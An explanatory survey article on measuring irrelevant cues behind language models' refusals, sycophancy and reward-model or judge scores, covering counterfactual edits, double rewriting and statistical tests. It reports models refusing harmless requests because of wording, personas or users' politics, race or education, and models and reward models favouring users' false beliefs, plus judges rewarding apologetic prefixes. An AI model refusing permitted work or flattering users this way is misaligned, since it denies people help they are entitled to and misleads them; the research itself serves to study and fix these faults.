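# Automated search for irrelevant cues behind language models' refusals, sycophancy and scores

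## What does it mean for a decision to rest on an irrelevant cue?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make decisions as they write text. They help with a request or refuse it, accept what a user has said or correct it, and, when asked to grade work, pick the better of two answers. Researchers have found that these decisions sometimes depend on features of the text that should not affect them.

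Suppose someone asks a language model "How do I open a locked filing cabinet when I've lost the key?" and gets sensible advice. Someone else asks "Can you help me open a locked filing cabinet? I've lost the key", and the model declines. Both people want the same advice, and it is equally harmless to give. If the words "Can you help me" caused the refusal, the model's decision rested on an irrelevant cue. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives this phrase as an example of harmless wording that safety training can tie to refusal.

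### Four kinds of decision

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, makes a model less useful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) calls this "false refusal" and cites earlier studies that attribute it to superficial wording.

Sycophancy is a shift in a model's answer towards what the user believes or wants, sacrificing accuracy or independent judgment. How much it matters depends on the setting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the examples of medicine and law, where a model can confirm an unsafe belief, and mathematical proof, where it can return a confident error that a human then has to catch.

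Most users never see a reward model at work. It is a model that gives a response a numerical score, and developers use the scores to train other models. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked one of the two as better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard training loss, which takes its name from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences:

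loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the person preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer y⁺. As the gap grows from 0 to 2, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and the loss falls from about 0.69 to about 0.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss across the whole dataset. The formula has no term for *why* the person preferred y⁺. If the better responses also happened to be longer, a score that rises with length will also reduce the loss.

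Whatever the reward model has picked up, the next stage of training can spread. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability of giving response y equals its old probability times e^(β·r(x, y)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one; β measures how hard the training pushes. It follows that the share of responses with some attribute changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

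where p is the share before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) among responses with and without the attribute, and Z is the average over all responses. So an attribute becomes more common whenever m₁ exceeds m₀, whether or not it makes responses any better. The same researchers tried this out on agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts the endorsements scored higher on average. When they then sampled several responses and kept the top scorer, larger samples brought more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

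LLM judges make the remaining kind of decision. These are language models that developers prompt to grade a response or choose the better of two. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) says their use has spread because human graders, though good, are slow and expensive. Safety testing relies on LLM judges especially heavily, and a judge that responds to an irrelevant cue there can score the less safe of two models higher.

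### Correlation, reliance, irrelevance

Here, an attribute is any feature of a text that a reader can name and judge present or absent, such as "contains a bulleted list" or "mentions the user's profession". A cue is an attribute that someone suspects of changing a model's decision. A model *relies* on a cue if the cue causally affects its decision, meaning that adding or removing the cue while keeping everything else as constant as possible changes the decision, or at least how often the model makes it.

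People often confuse three claims about a cue: that it correlates with a label in some dataset, that a given model uses it, and that the model should not use it.

A cue can correlate with a label in the data without a model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might correlate with one of those labels. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, meaning that the odds of the associated label were about ten times higher when the pattern was present. They then had a model rewrite examples to remove a pattern while keeping the logical relation the same, and measured how much the predictions of two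 trained classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, changed. Neither classifier used the "always"/"never" pattern. Of the ten patterns they had selected, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Both had trained on the same data, so reliance has to be established separately for each model.

No experiment on a model can settle whether it *ought* to use a cue. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) closely read 65 papers on "spurious" correlations. In statistics the word means a correlation without causation, but very few of the papers relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would carry over to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it would do harm. One example is a classifier that learned to detect pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place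 on the patient before a chest X-ray. The token has nothing to do with lungs, relying on it fails at a hospital with different practices, no doctor would read a scan that way, and patients could be harmed. It is a bad cue by all four standards, so this case can be judged without choosing among them.

For language models, one has to choose a standard before calling a cue irrelevant. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness. A reward model with the same preference is working correctly if the standard is to judge as humans do, but is defective if the standard is factual accuracy.

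A cue is irrelevant only by some stated standard for the task. For refusals, a plausible standard is that the decision should depend on what the user is asking for and what harm the answer could do. For a judge, the standard would be the criteria in its instructions. A cue can correlate strongly with a label and still be relevant. In film reviews, words of praise go with positive labels because praise is what the task measures, so it is not a flaw for a classifier to use them. Ravuru and Srivastava found that editing individual sentiment patterns out of reviews hardly affected one such classifier. But their edits were meant to preserve the overall sentiment, so the classifier may have relied on the remaining words.

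### Two cues that people can reasonably argue about

A multiple-choice question might include the line "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C." The professor's opinion is evidence, and a student who had no idea of the answer would be foolish to ignore it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) nevertheless treats such a line as a shortcut, because it can lead a model to skip the reasoning and adopt the suggestion whether or not it is right.

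Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, consider whether sycophancy is a response to evidence. They gave four frontier models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) exam questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models switched far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also switched more often when the source's stated track record was better. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. This behaviour looks more like weighing evidence badly than like flattery.

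They define factual sycophancy as giving a user's claim more weight than its support warrants, and they acknowledge that they have no general rule for how much weight that is. The ranking of models can depend on how much weight is considered warranted. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%, and on half of those questions the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 is much the better model if expert opinion counts as an irrelevant cue, but if expert opinion counts as evidence, Opus 5 gives it too little weight.

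*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a distinction that is easier to apply. It compares bare pressure, where the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, with a relevant reference note and with the same note presented as the user's own claim. The model should be able to use the note to correct a wrong answer, whoever supplies the note, but should not abandon a right answer under pressure alone. This distinction seems sound, but the famous professor, who offers authority and no argument, still falls somewhere between the pressure and the note.

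Apologies raise a different difficulty because models commonly apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies correlate with safe behaviour. In the safety portion of RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava found an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals. A judge that checked only for "I'm sorry" would score fairly well on such data.

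In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether LLM judges rate a response as safer when it opens with an apology but is otherwise the same. They added a stock apology and a statement of refusal to the start of responses to risky prompts and left the rest unchanged. In one example, the apology is followed by the conspiracy-theory tweets that the user had asked for. Eleven LLM judges had to say which version was safer, and the right answer was always a tie. A score of 100 means that the judge always picked the apologetic version, −100 that it always picked the other, and 0 that it favoured neither. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. Command R favoured the version without the apology, scoring −49, while Command R Plus scored −2 and called nearly all the ties correctly. These models are now old. The effect was also much smaller in a more ordinary comparison between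 responses from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

The apology doesn't seem to be a legitimate reason, even if a disclaimer softens what follows. It would be good evidence of a refusal to someone who could read only the first line, but the judge has the whole response, and the tweets show whether the model refused. The professor's case is harder because the professor may know something that the model does not.

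### Why training produces reliance

The usual explanation is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this name for a family of failures in which a model learns a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned position rather than shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures perfectly, so a test set with the same layout could not have shown which one the network had learned.

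Safety training contains the same ambiguity. Xue and colleagues discuss a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the fakery is objectionable, but the training example pairs the entire request with a refusal, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". To test what a model learns from such examples, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request, then gave the cleaned requests to a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed its refusals. Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of them. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them, but this is weak evidence because it had seen only refusals. A more informative run added ordinary harmless requests and gave them most of the weight. The model still refused 71% of the cleaned requests, and the rate fell to 45% as the wording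 moved further from the originals.

Adding more ordinary data does not reliably help, as Geirhos and colleagues had already argued for images. Xue and colleagues found that after safety training with about 22,000 general harmless examples, the Llama model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned requests instead, it refused 1%. (It also complied with somewhat more of the harmful requests, so the repair had a price.)

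A model may not learn to rely on a cue even when its training data links that cue unevenly to one kind of question. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) to decide when to search the web and when to run Python code. In one experiment, a tag related to web search appeared in the factual training questions. Adding that tag to school mathematics problems after training raised needless searches by 39 points. Another experiment put code-related tags in the mathematics training questions, with the same imbalance, but needless use of Python on the main factual test set barely changed.

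So we can't tell from the training data, or from experience with another model, which cues a given model has picked up. Testing for a list of known biases, such as length and bold type, can't reveal cues that aren't on the list. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of image recognition, where existing methods often assume a fixed set of concepts to check. Programs that propose their own cues can find more. Classifiers trained on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, are known to react to mentions of eight identity groups. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their association with the toxic label, the top ten were all insults. Their own program, which had no access to the group labels, recovered six of the eight groups, missing "male" and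 "female".

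## How can one show that a cue changed a decision?

The most direct test is to compare a model's decisions on a counterfactual pair, two versions of a text that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. Researchers vary the user's message to study refusals or sycophancy, and usually vary the response being graded to study a reward model or an LLM judge.

Comparing texts that already have an attribute with texts that lack it, without editing them, can give misleading results. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method and explains why it fails. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. A reward model that lowers scores for typos but not for negative sentiment will then score the positive reviews higher on average, so it will appear to reward positive sentiment. Collecting more reviews doesn't help if the negative ones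 still contain more typos.

With counterfactual pairs, the effect size for a numerical score is an average difference. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define it as

effect on a score = average of [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ]

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response with the attribute, y₀ the same response without it, and r the score. For a judge that only picks the better of two responses, they use the share of pairs in which it picks y₁, counting a tie as half. A judge that is indifferent to the attribute gets 0.5.

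For a yes/no decision, the effect size is a difference between two rates:

effect on a decision = p₁ − p₀

A cue's effect size is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of "yes" decisions when the cue is present and p₀ the share when it is absent. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer on 2,500 applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, an effect size of 0.037.

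### What else an edit changes

A program can delete an opinion from a mathematics problem without changing anything else, as *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does. But most attributes are harder to separate from the text around them, so researchers ask a language model, the rewriter, to add or remove them. To turn a paragraph into a bulleted list, the rewriter has to break up sentences and drop the words that joined them, which often makes the text shorter and brisker. If the score then rises, the cause may be the list format, the length or the tone.

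Rewriters also make unrequested changes. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one attribute and "nothing else", but it corrected typos almost every time. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. After two changes of sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes contained the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

These extra changes can outweigh the effect under study. One film review in their data began with a vowel, was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o then rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing only the first two texts would have wrongly suggested that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

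### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues propose that last step as the remedy. Suppose a response with a bulleted list scores 5.0. The rewriter removes the list, and the score falls to 4.2. The rewriter then puts a list back, and the score rises to 4.6.

The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8. The original and the final text both contain a list, but their scores differ by 0.4, so the rewriter must have changed something else that affects the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewritten texts, which both contain the rewriter's other changes, gives a corrected estimate of 4.6 − 4.2 = 0.4.

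If a response starts without a list, the rewriter adds one and then removes it, and the effect is the first rewrite's score minus the second's. The overall estimate averages over responses that start with a list and those that don't. Reber and colleagues also report the two groups separately, since the effect of a list may differ between them.

A little algebra shows why the correction works. Write the score as a(w) + b(e), where w is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not, and e stands for everything else that the rewriter might disturb. Then, for a response that starts with the attribute:

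original − first rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + b(e₀) − b(e₁)

second rewrite − first rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + b(e₂) − b(e₁)

The effect we want is a(1) − a(0). In the lower line, e₁ and e₂ both come from the rewriter, so b(e₂) − b(e₁) should average out to zero over many responses. The b terms in the upper line need not cancel, even on average, because e₀ belongs to a text that the rewriter never touched. Since the cancellation in the lower line holds only on average, the 0.4 from a single response could easily be off.

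The argument needs two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding the attribute or removing it. There is some reason to doubt this. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded the quality of ordinary rewrites from 1 to 10, and they averaged 9.38 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. This gap suggests that the errors differ, but it doesn't show which way they push a reward model's score. There is also an example in Reber and colleagues' own data, where a sentence calling some vegetables "popular choices" became "unpopular choices" and then, on the way back, "unique and exciting options!", which is much more positive than the original.

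Double rewriting removes the effects of the rewriter's habits, such as fixing typos, but it can't remove a change that comes with the attribute itself. For example, if adding a list always shortens a text and removing one always lengthens it, the change in length doesn't cancel because it depends on the direction of the edit.

The other assumption is that the attribute's effect on the score doesn't depend on the side effects. Suppose lists raise a reward model's score only in text without spelling mistakes. GPT-4o's rewrites have almost no spelling mistakes, so the method would measure the effect of lists in correctly spelled text and overstate it for originals with mistakes.

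Reber and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the answer in advance. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, raising the share of misspelled words step by step. The typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should have no effect. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the first letter's effect fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

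Their next test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured how much a review's length affected the classifier's output. The true effect should be about zero. They changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but fell slightly, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed. On a third dataset, they measured how much helpfulness affected a reward model's score as they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect was unknown, but it should not have changed with the correlation. The naive estimate grew, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. The double-rewrite estimate varied less than the single-rewrite one.

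The typo test suits the method well because GPT-4o fixes typos in whichever direction it is editing, as the first assumption requires. The other tests are less tailored to the method, but in them a single rewrite already removed most of the error. Still, rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60, and the choice of method matters for real reward models, where the naive method gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Some of the reported preference for long answers may therefore come from how people measured it.

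### Checking the edit

Another safeguard is to use several rewriters. Wang and colleagues confirm their findings with three models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), reasoning that unrelated models are less likely to share the same flaws. They also ask for minimal edits that keep the length and content roughly the same, and they steer their search away from attributes that would require a major rewrite. They concede that none of this guarantees a clean separation between the cue and other changes. If using a list shortens a text, it will probably do so whichever model rewrites it.

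One can also throw out bad edits before testing anything. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check whether the edits for each candidate cue changed anything besides the cue, and dropped 42% of the candidates as a result. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* adds mechanical checks, such as requiring a rewrite to have between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original.

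Even an edit that changes only the cue also changes the wording, and new wording alone can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate doesn't by itself show gender bias.

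Their remedy is a neutral control edit, a change of about the same size that should make no difference to the answer. The size matters because, on one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases altered more of the text. A control can be as simple as replacing "said" with "stated" and "Monday" with "Tuesday", as *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) does. To test whether "Can you help me" causes refusals, one could add another polite phrase of similar length to the same requests and see whether refusals rise as much.

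Yang and colleagues used such controls to re-examine a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of them concerned gender. All 5 came from adding exclamations and words like "very", and only in the smaller model. The method can detect large effects, since swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's when the question was "Is this patient male?" But it may well miss weaker effects, because the study had only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase of a medical case can alter its meaning slightly, which makes a cue's effect harder to distinguish from the paraphrase's.

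### Decisions that change with no edit at all

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should in principle give the same answer every time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times each at several temperatures, and had another model label every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests still received more than one label. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% did.

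Some of that variation came from the labelling model, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses. The rest came from the models under test, whose responses varied most on requests they were more likely to help with. This is a concern for work on over-refusal, where the requests of interest are often borderline.

The noise floor is the rate at which a decision changes between identical runs. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a medical agent by running each of sixteen invented cases ten times. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time, but the rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The noise floor therefore has to be measured with the same model, settings and decision as the experiment.

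It would seem natural to subtract the floor from the share of decisions that change after an edit and call the remainder the effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this badly understates it. If a model refuses a given request with probability p₀ without the cue and p₁ with it, then

expected share of changed decisions = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

where the floor for each version is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two independent runs disagree. Suppose a cue raises the probability of refusal from 0.5 to 0.6. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, with an average of 0.49, and the expected share of changed decisions is 0.50. A rise of ten points in refusals adds a single point to the changes, and a modest experiment would never notice it.

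Re-running the same text measures only the model's own randomness, so it can't replace neutral edits. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects exceeded this randomness, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

### Counting which way the decisions change

Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, while a cue that matters should change decisions mostly in one direction. McNemar's test relies on this difference. Take 1,000 harmless requests, each in two versions, with and without the phrase "Can you help me". Suppose the model makes the same decision on both versions of 945 requests, refuses only with the phrase on 40, and refuses only without it on 15. The phrase has raised the refusal rate by (40 − 15)/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points.

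If the phrase made no difference, each of the 55 changed pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 55 tosses of a fair coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4

This statistic gives a p-value of about 0.0008 (from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom), which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the phrase had no effect. Other versions of the test give slightly larger values. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which would give about 0.0012 here. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates the coin-toss probability exactly, which would give about 0.0010. All three count as strong evidence by the usual standard of 0.05.

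The 945 unchanged pairs don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the effect size. If the same 40 and 15 changes had occurred among 100,000 requests, p would still be about 0.0008, but the phrase would have raised refusals by only 0.025 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that one run of each version is enough for the test, because noise is equally likely to change the decision in either direction. The pairs must be independent, so a thousand pairs made from fifty requests would not count as a thousand independent pairs. For numerical scores, one can use a paired t-test on the score differences instead.

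McNemar's test can miss a cue that works in opposite directions on different requests. If "Can you help me" caused 30 refusals of medical questions and prevented 30 refusals of legal ones, the statistic would be zero. The test also can't separate the cue's effect from the effect of anything else the edit changed. If some other polite phrase moved 38 requests to refusal and 16 the other way, the effect wouldn't be specific to "Can you help me", however small its p-value.

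### Testing a hundred cues

A p-value of 0.0008 is convincing if the researcher planned from the start to test a single cue, but an automated search may test a hundred. Even if none had any effect, about five would pass a threshold of 0.05 by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to at most 5%. For 100 cues the threshold becomes 0.05/100 = 0.0005, so "Can you help me", with a p-value of 0.0008, fails. The rule is strict, and the phrase would have passed if the split had been 41 to 14 instead of 40 to 15. Arcuschin and colleagues use this correction and also test in stages so that they can stop early on clear cases. They accept that they will miss some real but small effects.

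The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported cues. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the cues by p-value from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With 100 cues and a target of 5%, the limit for the cue in position k is 0.05 × k/100. One finds the last cue whose p-value is at or below its limit, then reports that cue and every cue ranked before it.

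If four other cues had smaller p-values than "Can you help me", the phrase would rank fifth, its limit would be 0.0025, and it would pass. If it had the smallest p-value of all, its limit would be 0.0005, and it would pass only if some cue with a larger p-value met its own limit. The verdict on one cue depends on the others because a few mistakes are tolerable among many strong results, but not when the search finds only one borderline result.

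Bonferroni seems the better choice for showing that a particular model relies on a particular cue. For drawing up a list of candidate cues, controlling the false discovery rate misses fewer real ones, provided that someone tests the candidates again on held-out data, meaning examples kept aside during the search. Wang and colleagues also use these two stages, although they choose their candidates by effect size. They apply Bonferroni only at the end, on held-out prompts, and correct only for the number of candidates that reached that stage. This is valid because they did not use those prompts in the earlier rounds. If 20 of the 100 cues reached that stage, the threshold would be 0.0025, and a new p-value of 0.0008 for "Can you help me" would pass.

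## Which irrelevant cues make models refuse harmless requests?

Early tests for over-refusal used requests that sound dangerous but are safe. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes XSTest (2024) as the first test set for this purpose. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench followed the same year with 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories.

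Both test sets measure how often a model refuses when it shouldn't. The refusal rate doesn't show which feature of a prompt caused a refusal, because a prompt that sounds dangerous differs from an ordinary one in many ways. Studies that vary a single feature give better evidence about causes. Many of them vary identity, either the user's or that of a person whose views the model has to imagine.

### Imagined judges

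Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 15 personas, including "a Black person", "a Muslim person" and "an able-bodied person". The models had to rate how offensive or polite a text was, or decide whether one sentence followed from another. Each prompt had nine wordings, and the researchers tested random combinations of persona and wording because testing all of them would have taken too long.

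With a persona in the prompt, the models' average refusal rate was 14.68% in the offensiveness task, 5.64% in the politeness task and 1.37% in the inference task. Refusal rates varied widely between models. In the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the prompts, while Qwen2.5 32B refused none. In the inference task, almost all the refusals came from two Llama 2 models, and no other model refused more than 0.15% of the prompts.

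For five models, the paper gives the gap between prompts with and without a persona in the offensiveness task. Subtracting the gap from the first rate gives the second:

| Model | With a persona | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% | 12.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0.0% | 17.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.0% | 13.2 points |
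| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.8 points |

Llama 2 13B refused three quarters of the prompts even without a persona, so most of its refusals must have a cause other than the persona. The Qwen and Gemma models in the table hardly ever refused without a persona.

Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged over models, "a Black person" led to the most refusals (14.67%), followed by "a White person" (12.34%), and "an able-bodied person" led to the fewest (4.24%). Extra caution about disadvantaged groups can't fully explain this pattern, since "a White person" ranked second. For "a Black person", the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused 48% of requests on average and the Gemma 2 models 9%, while some other models never refused.

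Some of these refusals may not have been mistakes. A typical persona prompt reads "Would a Black person classify the following text as offensive or not offensive?", whereas the version without a persona just tells the model to classify the text. To answer the persona prompt, the model has to guess what members of a group think, and it might reasonably decline to avoid stereotyping. The inference task is a fairer test, since whether one sentence follows from another doesn't depend on who is judging, and the newer models almost never refused on that task.

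In the same experiment, an instruction about the form of the answer looks like a stronger cue than the choice of persona in some models, though it has no bearing on whether the request is harmful. A third of the prompts left the form open, and the others added "Only answer with the label". Qwen1.5 32B refused 52% of the open prompts but only 17% of all prompts, so it can hardly have refused any of those with the instruction. The figures for Gemma 2 9B (40% and 13%) imply the same.

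### What a keyword label misses

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This misses refusals worded differently. They acknowledge that the true refusal rates may be slightly higher, but expect the missed refusals to be spread evenly enough not to change the results.

The list can also count answers as refusals, because it includes "no" followed by a comma. That is a natural way to begin an answer to "Would a Black person classify…?" but not a response to an instruction to classify a text. Some of the apparent effect of personas may therefore come from answers mislabelled as refusals. One of the open wordings puts the persona first ("A Black person would label this text as…"), which makes "no" a less natural reply. In a regression that adjusted for model, task and persona, its odds of a recorded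 refusal were about a fifth of those for "Given a text, would a Black person classify it as…". This is consistent with some of the refusals being answers, although the wording could also have affected genuine refusals.

Keyword lists can also miss more refusals for some groups of users than for others. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, labelled more than 225,000 responses from conversational models, chiefly GPT-3.5, using both keywords and GPT-4o. When a user asks how people cheat on tests, a model may say that it can't help, or it may suggest studying harder. Both responses decline the request, but a keyword list finds only the first. Users who introduced themselves as teenagers got the fewest stock refusals of any age group because the model tended to change the subject instead. By GPT-4o's labels, the model refused teenagers more often than older users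 when they asked for right-wing political arguments, so a study that relied on keywords could have reached the opposite conclusion about age.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the program initially classified refusals as unreadable answers because the keyword list used straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.

### Who is asking

The most current evidence on users' stated identity comes from political questions. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, put a short biography before questions from national election surveys. Each biography gave the user's race, gender, age, education and politics, and the researchers used 2,700 combinations. Two users could thus differ in just one word, such as "liberal" or "conservative". Three models refused at clearly different rates depending on that word:

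| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but they differed in how often they refused neutral users. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, so declaring either allegiance made a refusal more likely. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users about as often as conservatives, so only declaring a liberal allegiance made much difference.

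Race also affected refusals, but the group refused most often varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users 43% of the time and every other group between 25% and 31%. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users most. In the Llama models, gender, age and education had smaller effects, of 2 to 6 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the prompts, with no large difference between users, and the open models outside the Llama family refused less than 1%.

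The topic had a much larger effect than any of these attributes. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion and 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine. A developer may well want a model to stay out of the abortion debate, so these refusals aren't necessarily errors. But if the decision should depend on the question and the harm an answer could cause, a conservative and a liberal who ask the same question should get the same treatment.

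Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results also depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. It explicitly refused only 5.4% of the prompts, and no attribute changed that rate by as much as 5 points. But 41% of the prompts still had no usable answer after up to five retries. Most of these failures were general overviews of the issue that left out the requested rating. Failures were more common for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%), a gap that disappears when counting only explicit refusals.

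An older experiment by Li and colleagues found a different political pattern. GPT-3.5 refused requests for political arguments more often when the request clashed with the politics suggested by the user's introduction. It refused conservative requests 44% of the time when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. For liberal requests, it refused conservative users 68% of the time and liberal users 40%. The researchers describe this as sycophancy. Supporting a football team had a similar effect. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more the model's refusals resembled those it gave to conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

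These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused inconsistently. The introductions, which ChatGPT wrote, ran to several sentences and differed in much more than identity. As a check, the researchers compared two sets of introductions for Black users with each other, and did the same for White users. Political refusals did not differ significantly between sets for the same group, but refusals of requests for prohibited information did. This makes the political result more convincing than their finding that the model refused to give such information more often to younger, female and Asian-American users.

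A user's education and command of English also affected how often one older model refused. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with or without a biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer 3.61% of the time without a biography, and almost 11% when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker. In one refusal it called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such rise. These refusals are hard to justify as preventing harm, because the model gave other users the answers.

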